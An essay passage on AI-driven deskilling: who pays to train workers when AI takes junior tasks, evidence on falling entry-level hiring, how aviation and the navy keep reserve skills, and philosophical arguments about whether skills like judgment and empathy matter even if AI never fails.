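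Becker's prediction that firms won't pay for portable skills still holds when workers choose jobs mainly for other reasons, such as location. Even when one firm pays, its competitor may not. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that doesn't train its workers at all earns nearly 4 percent more per worker than a competitor that trains its workers fully, because it can hire people the competitor trained.

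The model is theoretical, and some of its assumptions don't fit the evidence. It assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI never lose skill, but very experienced pilots do get rusty. It also assumes that everyone can tell when the AI has failed, so the worker's skill is valuable only as a backup and not for catching errors nobody else has noticed, which is what the supervision argument is about. Finally, it assumes that every task earns the same revenue, so a task that goes wrong during an outage loses no more money than any other. In a hospital, the harm could be far greater, and mostly to the patient. The last two assumptions probably make the model understate how much skill is worth, though they don't change who pays for it.

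### Juniors who paid for training with their work

The model starts with a worker who already has a job. Keeping skill in reserve for longer than one career also requires new experts, who have traditionally learned by working for experienced ones.

Beane's *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* describes a sculptor's twelve-year-old apprentice in ancient Athens, who fetches lumber, hauls marble and cleans up after the older boys. The sculptor gets cheap labour and the boy gets to watch a master at work. Beane studied what happened to a modern version of this arrangement when hospitals bought surgical robots. In open surgery, the surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so the trainee takes part. A surgeon at a robot's console can control the instruments without that help. Beane found that many trainees mostly watched as a result, although nobody had decided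 to stop training them.

AI may take over the routine office work that pays for training junior staff. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains how law firms could afford to train people who might leave. A firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts, which more than covered the associate's pay while they learned. Garicano's co-author Luis Rayo told Kellogg Insight in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". If AI reviews the contracts, the firm has to train the associate at a loss, and a competitor can still hire them afterwards.

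But AI can also make a fully trained person more productive, which makes training more valuable. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who is only just better than the AI. If the trained person produces more than about 2.72 times as much, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that threshold, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could make the whole career unprofitable.

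The threshold is Euler's number, e, and a simpler version of the bargain shows how it can arise. Suppose a trainee works unpaid but can leave at any time and earn whatever their skill produces. They will stay only if their skill grows at least as fast as the interest rate, since otherwise they would do better to leave. Longer training gives the senior more years of free work, but the trainee has to start at a lower skill level, so the early work is worth less. The most profitable length for the senior is one divided by the interest rate, which is ten years at 10 percent. The trainee then starts at 1/e of full skill, or about 37 percent.

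An AI that outperforms only people below that level changes nothing. If it outperforms everyone below 60 percent of full skill, the senior has to bring trainees up to 60 percent before their work is worth anything. Training then lasts about five years and is worth 17 percent less to the senior. If the AI reaches 90 percent, training lasts about one year and is worth 74 percent less. Actual trainees are paid, so the durations aren't realistic, but the example shows why the gap between the AI and an expert matters more than the number of tasks the AI takes over.

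### Learning from the second best

Juniors can keep their jobs and still learn less. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) studies tacit knowledge, which people can't fully write down and must learn by working with someone who has it. In his model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts, and each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. Novices would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their future skill, so they can offer only their work in exchange.

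When machines take over some of the work novices do, the best experts hire fewer novices. The other novices still find jobs, but with weaker experts, and so become weaker experts themselves. Output rises at first because the machines are more productive, but then grows more slowly in every later generation.

With Ide's illustrative values, output jumps by 68 percent when the machines arrive. One period later it is 41 percent higher than it would have been without them, after two periods it is 19 percent higher, and after three it is slightly lower. Judging by his discount rate, a period lasts about ten years, so the economy would be ahead for nearly three decades. A government or company that looked only at the first ten years would consider the change a great success.

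The result depends on how many juniors an expert can take on. If AI saves experts enough time to run more projects, the best experts may take on more novices, and knowledge would spread faster. Technology that creates new work for novices has the same effect. Ide thinks the early evidence looks more like displacement, but he admits that nobody has tracked where the displaced juniors go. The evidence that proximity to experts matters is better. He cites a study of a large American company in which younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

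### Are companies hiring fewer juniors?

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They compared occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development, with less exposed ones.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations more exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the less exposed occupations it grew by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment didn't fall. The change came mainly from companies hiring fewer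 young people rather than losing more of them.

The pattern also fits the worry about apprenticeships in other ways. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Young workers lost ground in jobs that rely on written-down knowledge, and experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge.

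Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so neither a slump in the technology industry nor expensive borrowing fully explains it.

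Other studies have produced conflicting results. Ide cites one in which companies that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 percent relative to companies that didn't, with no effect on seniors. But he also cites research that found gains for younger American workers, and a Danish study that found little effect on earnings even though many people used chatbots. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, quoted by IntuitionLabs, analyzed job postings and found it "difficult to attribute" the slowdown in entry-level hiring to AI. Postings are an imperfect guide to hiring, though, because employers can use AI to write advertisements for jobs they have little intention of filling.

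*New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that AI isn't the main or only cause of graduate unemployment. *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (Human Resources Director, 2026) covers another, which found that most firms will keep hiring for entry-level jobs. Both could be true even if AI reduces hiring somewhat, since a firm that cuts its graduate intake from 20 to 12 is still hiring.

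Companies are probably hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, and AI is plausibly part of the reason. The cause matters less for the supply of experts than for economic policy. If fewer people start as junior programmers for any reason, there will be fewer senior programmers in ten years. The employment figures also reflect only part of the problem, because a junior who hands every task to AI still counts as employed.

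### When automation makes a job more skilled

Taking tasks away from people doesn't always make their remaining work less skilled. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two occupations that computers changed a great deal. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements by hand. Computers took over much of the routine work and left the problem-solving. Inventory clerks used to work out prices and keep track of stock. Computers took over those tasks, which were the hardest in the job, and left mostly counting and stocking shelves.

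Between 1980 and 2018 the two occupations moved in opposite directions:

| Occupation | What computers mainly took over | Real hourly wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | The easier tasks | Up 39% | Down 32% |
| Inventory clerks | The harder tasks | Down 13% | Up 175% |

Autor and Thompson argue that each worker has to be able to do all the tasks that remain in a job. If automation removes the easy tasks, the average task gets harder, fewer people qualify, and those who do can earn more. If it removes the hard tasks, more people qualify and pay falls. They found this pattern across 303 American occupations. They measured how much expertise a task requires by how rare and specialised the words in its official description were, so that they didn't have to rely on their own judgment.

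Inventory clerks lost skilled work to a machine, as in Braverman's account of deskilling, but accounting clerks' jobs became more skilled. The data end before generative AI and describe occupations rather than individual workers. Accounting clerks' wages may have risen partly because less skilled clerks left, and those who left wouldn't have gained anything. Autor and Thompson also accept that accounting clerks may have become so productive that companies needed fewer of them.

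The same task can be hard in one job and easy in another. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of basic coding, which is routine for a senior engineer but a specialised skill for a junior developer. An AI that does basic coding could therefore make the senior's job more expert and the junior's less so. The senior would have a good reason to stay in practice, because their skill would pay better than before. But the senior learned that skill by doing basic coding, and the senior's higher pay doesn't help the junior learn it. A company could therefore benefit from its existing experts for years and still have no one to replace them when they leave.

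### How airlines and the navy do it

Airlines have solved part of this problem, mostly because governments required it. Under the standard US rules, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, though simulator landings can count. Captains must pass a proficiency check every year and have another check or simulator training about every six months. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train pilots in a simulator to handle certain situations by hand, such as a stall or the loss of reliable airspeed readings.

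Every airline has to pay to keep its pilots in practice, so none can undercut the others by skipping the training, and passengers cover the cost through fares. An airline that hires a competitor's pilot still has to keep that pilot in practice. Simulators let pilots practise emergencies without risking an aircraft or waiting for a real one.

The rules guarantee a minimum level of skill but not fluency. Hand-flying precision depends heavily on recent practice, so a simulator session every six months may not be enough for a long-haul pilot who rarely flies by hand in between. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, urged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often on ordinary flights when conditions were suitable. The advice wasn't binding, so each airline could decide whether to give up some of the autopilot's smoothness.

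The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it pointless. It resumed teaching the subject in 2015 out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the electronic systems. At first students got only a few hours of the basics, which kept costs low but left them with limited skill. An officer who once learned the method in a classroom will probably need time and a manual to use it at sea.

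Bringing back celestial navigation was fairly easy because international rules still require officers on merchant ships to learn it, so there were teachers, textbooks and tables. A company that lets its last expert leave may find the skill harder to recover, especially if it concerns the company's own software and nobody outside ever had it.

### Giving people work that an AI could do

Few employers outside aviation are required to maintain their workers' skills, but some have started doing so anyway. Singh and colleagues list several methods that companies and hospitals use. Some keep certain settings free of AI, or have people handle a minimum number of cases alone before getting access to it. Others ask people to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI.

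The most direct way to keep human skill in reserve is to assign people a share of the tasks that an AI could do. A software team might give its juniors one bug in five to fix by hand, choosing bugs that can wait a few days. The team could also have the AI fix the same bug and compare the two solutions. This would limit the damage from a beginner's mistakes and show the team how well its people perform without help. The AI's fix costs little, so nearly all the money pays for the junior's time.

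Software could also choose the trainees' tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) covers AI agents assigning work to people as well as the reverse. An agent that knew what each trainee had done could send them the cases that would teach them most. But the paper also notes that software that allocates work in ride-hailing and logistics has been linked to stress and worse jobs. Trainees may not appreciate being given slow work by a machine that could have done it in seconds, unless someone explains why and stops measuring them on speed.

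Governments could also pay for training where companies won't. Garicano points to Singapore, which refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs when firms provide certified training. He also suggests that competitors could share the cost through industry groups. Kellogg Insight describes another option, in which trainees repay the company by working for less after they finish. That would solve the company's problem by moving the cost to young people, and it would tie them to an employer they might have good reasons to leave.

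### How many people, and who chooses them?

The number of people who need to stay in practice depends on how the AI fails. If it makes scattered mistakes, one expert can settle the hard cases for a whole department. If it can go down completely, the employer needs enough people to do all the work that can't wait.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital's AI reads 400 scans a day, 40 of them urgent, and that a radiologist working alone can read 20 in a shift. One radiologist on each of three daily shifts could cover the urgent scans. A full-time doctor works about 220 shifts a year, so the hospital would need five people who can still read scans unaided. If none of the 400 scans could wait, it would need more than 30. A hospital could therefore keep far fewer radiologists in practice if it worked out in advance which scans it would postpone.

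The reserve also has to include people who are still learning. If 30 experts each work for 30 years, about one retires every year. If training takes five years and half the trainees drop out, the employer has to take on two new trainees a year and may have up to ten in training at once. An employer that counts only its current experts will think the reserve is fine until those experts start to retire. The most senior staff already have the skill, but they are likely to leave at about the same time.

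Cordasco's plan to keep a few people in practice leaves open who would choose them. If the company would bear most of the harm from an AI failure, it can reasonably decide for itself. If the failure would hurt patients or passengers, the company has less reason to spend enough, so a regulator should set a minimum, as aviation regulators do.

The workers should have a say too, because a general skill affects what they can earn elsewhere. An employer may decide that only three of its 30 workers still need to be able to write code by hand, but the other 27 would lose a skill that their next employer might want. The employer could at least tell them this before they lose the skill, and let them practise in working hours in return for somewhat lower pay. The three who stay in practice need a different protection, because they will usually finish less work than colleagues who let the AI do everything.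 If their manager ranks everyone by output, they will soon stop practising too.

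## Skills valued for more than what they produce

Nearly all the reasons given so far for keeping a skill depend on the AI making mistakes or being unavailable. Suppose neither ever happens. One person asks it to write to a friend whose father has just died, and it produces a warm letter that the friend will keep for years. Another gives it a folder of receipts and gets back an error-free tax return. After a few years of this, neither person can do the task alone. Has either lost anything?

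If only the letter and the tax return matter, people who hand these tasks to AI have lost nothing. The philosopher Sasha Mudd calls this way of judging mental work the "output standard", according to SmarterArticles' *The Output Standard* (2026). She warns that once institutions adopt it, learning, writing and public reasoning look dispensable as soon as machines can produce the same results. The forklift comparison doesn't fully answer the output standard, because people usually lift weights to be strong enough for something else, and a perfect tool could do that too. Showing that the letter writer has lost something requires explaining why it is good to have or use the skill at all.

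### Judgment, imagination and empathy

Appiah thinks most losses of skill are not serious. His main exception is "constitutive de-skilling", the erosion of the capacities that make people human, such as judgment, imagination, empathy and a feel for meaning and proportion. These capacities are what Appiah calls "daily practices", unlike celestial navigation, which sailors keep in reserve for an emergency.

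If Appiah is right, even a perfect tool can't make up for the loss of these skills. An AI can supply sound judgments or kind words for a letter, but using them doesn't give a person good judgment or make them kind. Appiah expects the damage to be subtle. He imagines people framing questions to suit the system and choosing from the replies it offers. Their conversations would get shallower, and they would use stock phrases where they once searched for the right word.

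This is a prediction, and Appiah offers no evidence that it has come true. It is also unclear how much delegation would do the harm, since delegating one letter won't ruin anyone's character. The phrase "what makes us human" is awkward, because people with little imagination are as human as anyone else. His claim is more convincing if it is about what sort of person it is good to be. In that case, the letter writer has some reason to worry, but the taxpayer has almost none.

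### Moral skill and practice

In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) gives a more detailed account of how people could lose such capacities, starting from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practising them. A child learns honesty by telling the truth many times, at first by imitating an honest person, and eventually can judge whom to tell, when and how much. Vallor thinks virtue requires both moral skill and the motivation to use it. Someone who sincerely wants to comfort a friend but has never comforted anyone may well say the wrong thing, and someone who knows exactly what to say might not bother to say it. If machines take over the occasions for practice, people will lose the skill and the virtue that depends on it.

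Vallor considers soldiers who leave decisions about lethal force to autonomous weapons. For the sake of argument, she grants roboticists' most optimistic prediction, that the weapons will make fewer errors in these decisions than the best-trained soldiers. She still thinks something would be missing, and draws a comparison with handicraft. Even if machines could make every beautiful and useful object, she says, it would be "sad and regrettable" if humans no longer could. She thinks moral skills have far more of this intrinsic value than craft skills do. But the comparison is unlikely to persuade readers who don't mind lacking craft skills themselves.

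Her stronger argument is that when soldiers exercise moral judgment, enemies have some reason to show restraint, civilians can welcome the soldiers home, and peace is more likely to last. An army of machines might kill fewer civilians and still leave more distrust. That is a good reason to keep the skill, but it doesn't refute the output standard, because trust is one of the outputs, and weapons that fail to produce it aren't perfect.

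The hard case is one where keeping soldiers in practice would lead to more deaths. Vallor accepts that any moral assessment must count a reduction in civilian deaths, and it is difficult to see how a soldier's moral development could outweigh it. Her proposal mostly avoids this conflict. She would limit automation to situations where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate. Elsewhere, soldiers would keep making the decisions, and AI would alert them to morally important features of the battlefield.

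Vallor's 2015 article on moral deskilling extends the argument to care, and *Rituals and Machines* (2019) explains the example of nursing. Nurses have to know what a patient needs and how to provide it in a comforting way, and they learn this only from experience with patients. If robots became as effective and welcome as nurses, people would have fewer chances to learn to care. Vallor doesn't oppose care robots, though. A robot that takes over the exhausting tasks could give nurses more time with their patients and therefore more practice at caring.

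Whether people would lose moral skill this way is an empirical question, which a research project at the Australian National University set out to investigate (*TWCF Project Description*). The answer probably depends on how much practice people still get. Someone who delegates one condolence letter still has other chances to be kind. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stunting people's characters. For example, a hospital that has replaced its night nurses with robots can't send anyone to hold a patient's hand at night, however kind the day staff are.

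### Surroundings that invite people to think

In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, the philosopher Avigail Ferdman (2025) also thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on individuals. Ferdman accepts that people may lose ordinary skills, such as basket-weaving or coding, without harm, but finds the loss always worrying when it affects core capacities. These are the abilities to know and reason, to create, to form relationships and act morally, and to make an effort of will. Ferdman holds that a good life partly consists in developing and using these capacities.

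An example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka shows why a perfect tool wouldn't help. A climber and a helicopter passenger can both stand on the summit of Everest and see the same view, but only the climber has achieved anything. Someone who thinks a good life consists of whatever a person enjoys or chooses may answer that the passenger is doing fine. No experiment can settle that disagreement, and Ferdman's argument depends on which side is right.

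Ferdman also argues that people need years of practice to develop these capacities, along with other people who can teach them and who think the capacities are worth having. Their surroundings can help or hinder this. A library, for instance, invites people to read. Ferdman calls surroundings "capacity-hostile" if they offer few such invitations and discourage people from looking for others. A washing machine does no harm, because it only saves drudgery. The danger comes when machines take over writing, searching, planning, navigating and deciding all at once. Ferdman says that only "virtuous superheroes", a borrowed phrase, would keep turning down an assistant that is always available and offering to do more.

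Ferdman's main example is an AI assistant that plans people's lives. A user might ask it how to fill a free hour, patch up a quarrel or find a partner, and do as it suggests. The user then follows plans instead of forming them, which Ferdman thinks is worse even if the plan is good and fits their values. That seems too strong, since people have always taken advice, and a user who rejects half of a suggested plan is still making decisions. But Ferdman points out that asking a friend for advice also deepens the friendship, and that a good mentor eventually steps back. Designers could imitate the mentor by building assistants that teach people to plan and then encourage them to manage without the assistant.

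### Protecting only what autonomy requires

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes a shorter list of skills to protect, those that make up the autonomy of a person or a community. They include the capacities to make informed decisions over a lifetime, to reach and maintain democratic decisions, and to do things that AI can't simulate, such as moral thinking. On this view, using a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator is acceptable, but asking a language model whom to date, or having one write a student's first academic essay, is objectionable.

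The proposal rests on four arguments. One is that people would need reserve skills if an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy, disabled their electronics. This argument doesn't apply if the tool is always available. Another is that dependence can be unhealthy. The other two appeal to the value of autonomy and to the right to an open future, which philosophers usually apply to children, whose options adults shouldn't close off too early. These two apply even if the tool is perfect, because someone who lets an AI choose their career and partner has hardly run their own life, even if both choices turn out to be excellent.

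The category of skills that AI can't simulate is less convincing. If AI can't do moral thinking, people should keep doing it simply because they have no adequate tool for it. If AI learns to do it, moral thinking drops out of the category, although people would presumably need it for their autonomy as much as before. The list of fundamental skills is also hard to keep short. As Morphenius points out, voters need a feel for numbers, so even arithmetic could count. But comforting a friend has little to do with autonomy, and the proposal covers it only if it counts as moral thinking.

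### The pulp mills and the bakery

Some workers have themselves described a loss when computers took over part of their work. In the 1980s the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff visited pulp mills in the southern United States that were switching from manual to computer control. Operators who had judged the pulp by how slick or sticky it felt now sat in air-conditioned rooms and watched numbers on screens. The new system was faster, cleaner and safer, but Appiah recounts that one operator compared the work to riding a powerful horse while someone sitting behind holds the reins.

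The sociologist Richard Sennett saw a similar change at a Boston bakery. In the 1970s the bakers were Greek men who could tell by sight and smell when the bread was ready. By the 1990s their successors tapped icons on a screen. The bread was still good, but one worker told Sennett, "I'm not really a baker", according to McCarraher's review of Sennett's book *The Corrosion of Character*. Another joked that she had the skills for baking, shoemaking, printing or anything else, meaning that she needed none.

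A customer who bought the bread would have noticed nothing, so the output standard misses something here. But these are only a few workers' remarks, and they may not all be about skill. The mill operator's complaint about the reins is at least partly about control. The bakery workers of the 1990s lacked a craft to be proud of, but they hadn't lost the old bakers' skill, because they were different people who had never learned it.

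The bakery's old ovens also burned the men's arms, and the heavy trays strained their backs. When machines made the work easier, women and people from other backgrounds got jobs there, although the pay was lower. At one of Zuboff's mills, some operators used the time freed from manual work to anticipate problems, and one said that "just thinking" had become part of the job. According to Publishers Weekly's review of Zuboff's 1988 book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, she hoped computers would give factory workers a deeper understanding of the science behind their work but didn't consider this inevitable. So a job can lose one source of meaning and gain another, depending on how the employer uses the machine.

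### Ability that belongs to a person and a tool together

One reply to all these worries is that the skill still exists, but now belongs to the person and the tool together. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while a woman called Inga recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and so counts as part of his mind, as long as he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what is written in it. Hutchins reached a related view by studying navigation on a US Navy ship, where some sailors took bearings, others passed them on and another plotted them on a chart, so that the team as a whole worked out the ship's position.

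Appiah accepts much of this. He recalls that the philosopher Hilary Putnam could talk about elms without being able to tell them from beeches, because other people could tell them apart. Andrew Wiles, he notes, proved Fermat's Last Theorem by relying on results he hadn't worked out himself. If ability has always been spread across people and their tools, AI is only the latest addition.

The reply works for the tax return. The taxpayer and the AI can file it together, and it makes no difference which of them knows the rules. (Software that someone opens once a year probably isn't part of their mind by Clark and Chalmers's test, but people who hire an accountant don't miss the accountant's skill either.)

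The idea that a person and a tool can share an ability works less well for the condolence letter. Otto could write one with his notebook, which might remind him of the dead man's jokes, and he would still be the one thinking about his friend. An AI that writes the whole letter replaces that thinking. Together the person and the AI have produced a kind letter, but the person has thought about the friend only for as long as it took to type the request. The ability would really be shared if someone who struggles with English told the AI what they remembered and had it find the words, because they would still be doing the thinking that matters.

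The friend may also care who wrote the letter, whereas the tax office doesn't care who filled in the form. Aylsworth and Castro (2026), in *Using AI, Using Humanity*, draw on Kant to argue that people have a duty to themselves to cultivate their own capacities. In *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*, Martin Sticker criticises their argument and suggests that Kantians should focus on Kant's rule against treating other people merely as means. His suggestion fits the letter better, because a friend who treasures it thinking the writer struggled over every sentence is mistaken, and the writer let them believe it. The AI's letter is therefore not a perfect substitute for the writer's own, even if it looks the same.

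### Swapping skills and keeping hobbies

People also give up skills willingly, and often gain by it. Appiah knows a neuroscientist who has AI draft the routine parts of grant proposals and doesn't care if he gets worse at writing them, because he would rather make discoveries. The taxpayer can likewise spend the saved weekend learning something else.

The letter writer can make a trade too, because there are other ways to comfort someone. People bought printed sympathy cards long before AI, and someone who signs one and brings dinner may be better at comforting than someone who writes beautifully but stays away. If Vallor is right, the practice of comforting matters, whether or not it involves letters. *Rituals and Machines* draws a compatible idea from Confucian ethics. People learn to be good partly by performing *li*, the rituals and courtesies that express care and respect, and performing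 them well requires adapting them to the person and the occasion. A community can replace one such ritual with another. But someone who has an AI write the letter, make the phone call and choose the flowers has given up the practice without replacing it.

This reply also assumes that people choose freely, but neither the mill operators nor the bakery workers chose the computers. Ferdman adds that people learn to value a capacity by developing it, so someone who has never got past a shallow level doesn't know what they are giving up.

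People can also keep a skill as a hobby. In middle-class homes in nineteenth-century Europe, people who wanted to hear a symphony often had to play it themselves, as a piano duet. The gramophone made that unnecessary, and many pianos went unused, but anyone who enjoyed playing could continue. Charles Ess, who writes about digital ethics, says that practising an instrument or a craft such as knitting brings a sense of mastery and deep contentment. A hobby can provide both, though Ess fears that autonomous systems will remove many opportunities to learn such skills.

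Hobbies can preserve crafts, but they are less suited to skills that people exercise towards each other. A taxpayer who enjoys sums can do the return by hand every year and compare it with the AI's, but nobody can write condolence letters as a hobby, because they need a bereaved friend to write to. Practising on imaginary deaths would improve the writing without consoling anyone. Vallor has a similar doubt about teaching moral judgment through wargames or virtual reality, which may lack the gravity of real situations. Even for crafts, a hobby can be only a partial answer, since the bakery worker could bake at home on Sundays but would still spend the week tapping icons.

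### Who can require a skill

A person's reason to keep a skill isn't automatically a reason for others to make them keep it. The duty Aylsworth and Castro describe is owed to oneself. It may give adults a good reason to write their own letters, but it doesn't give an employer or a government the right to check that they do.

Schools can require more than anyone else, because children haven't yet had the chance to find out which capacities they value. A school that let a pupil hand every essay to AI would be making that decision for them. The open future argument therefore supports making pupils write, argue and plan for themselves, and perhaps practise saying something difficult to another person. It doesn't support drilling them in tax forms, although they should learn enough to understand one.

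An employer can reasonably require skills that the job calls for. A care home can insist that its nurses talk to patients because the patients want it, but it would be odd for an accountancy firm to make its staff add up columns by hand to improve their characters. Employers also decide how much judgment a job leaves to the worker, however. The mill's owners could have given the operators more say over the computers without making anyone go back to judging the pulp by touch.

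The state has a strong reason to require a skill when other people would suffer from its loss, as they might if soldiers no longer knew when to hold fire. For most other capacities, Ferdman wants society to provide surroundings that encourage their use, such as public libraries and community centres, which adults remain free to ignore. A government that wants citizens to understand their taxes can send them a clear statement of what they paid and why, which would probably teach them more than filling in the return by hand. A grieving friend's disappointment is a good reason to write a condolence letter without AI, but hardly anyone would want a law about it.
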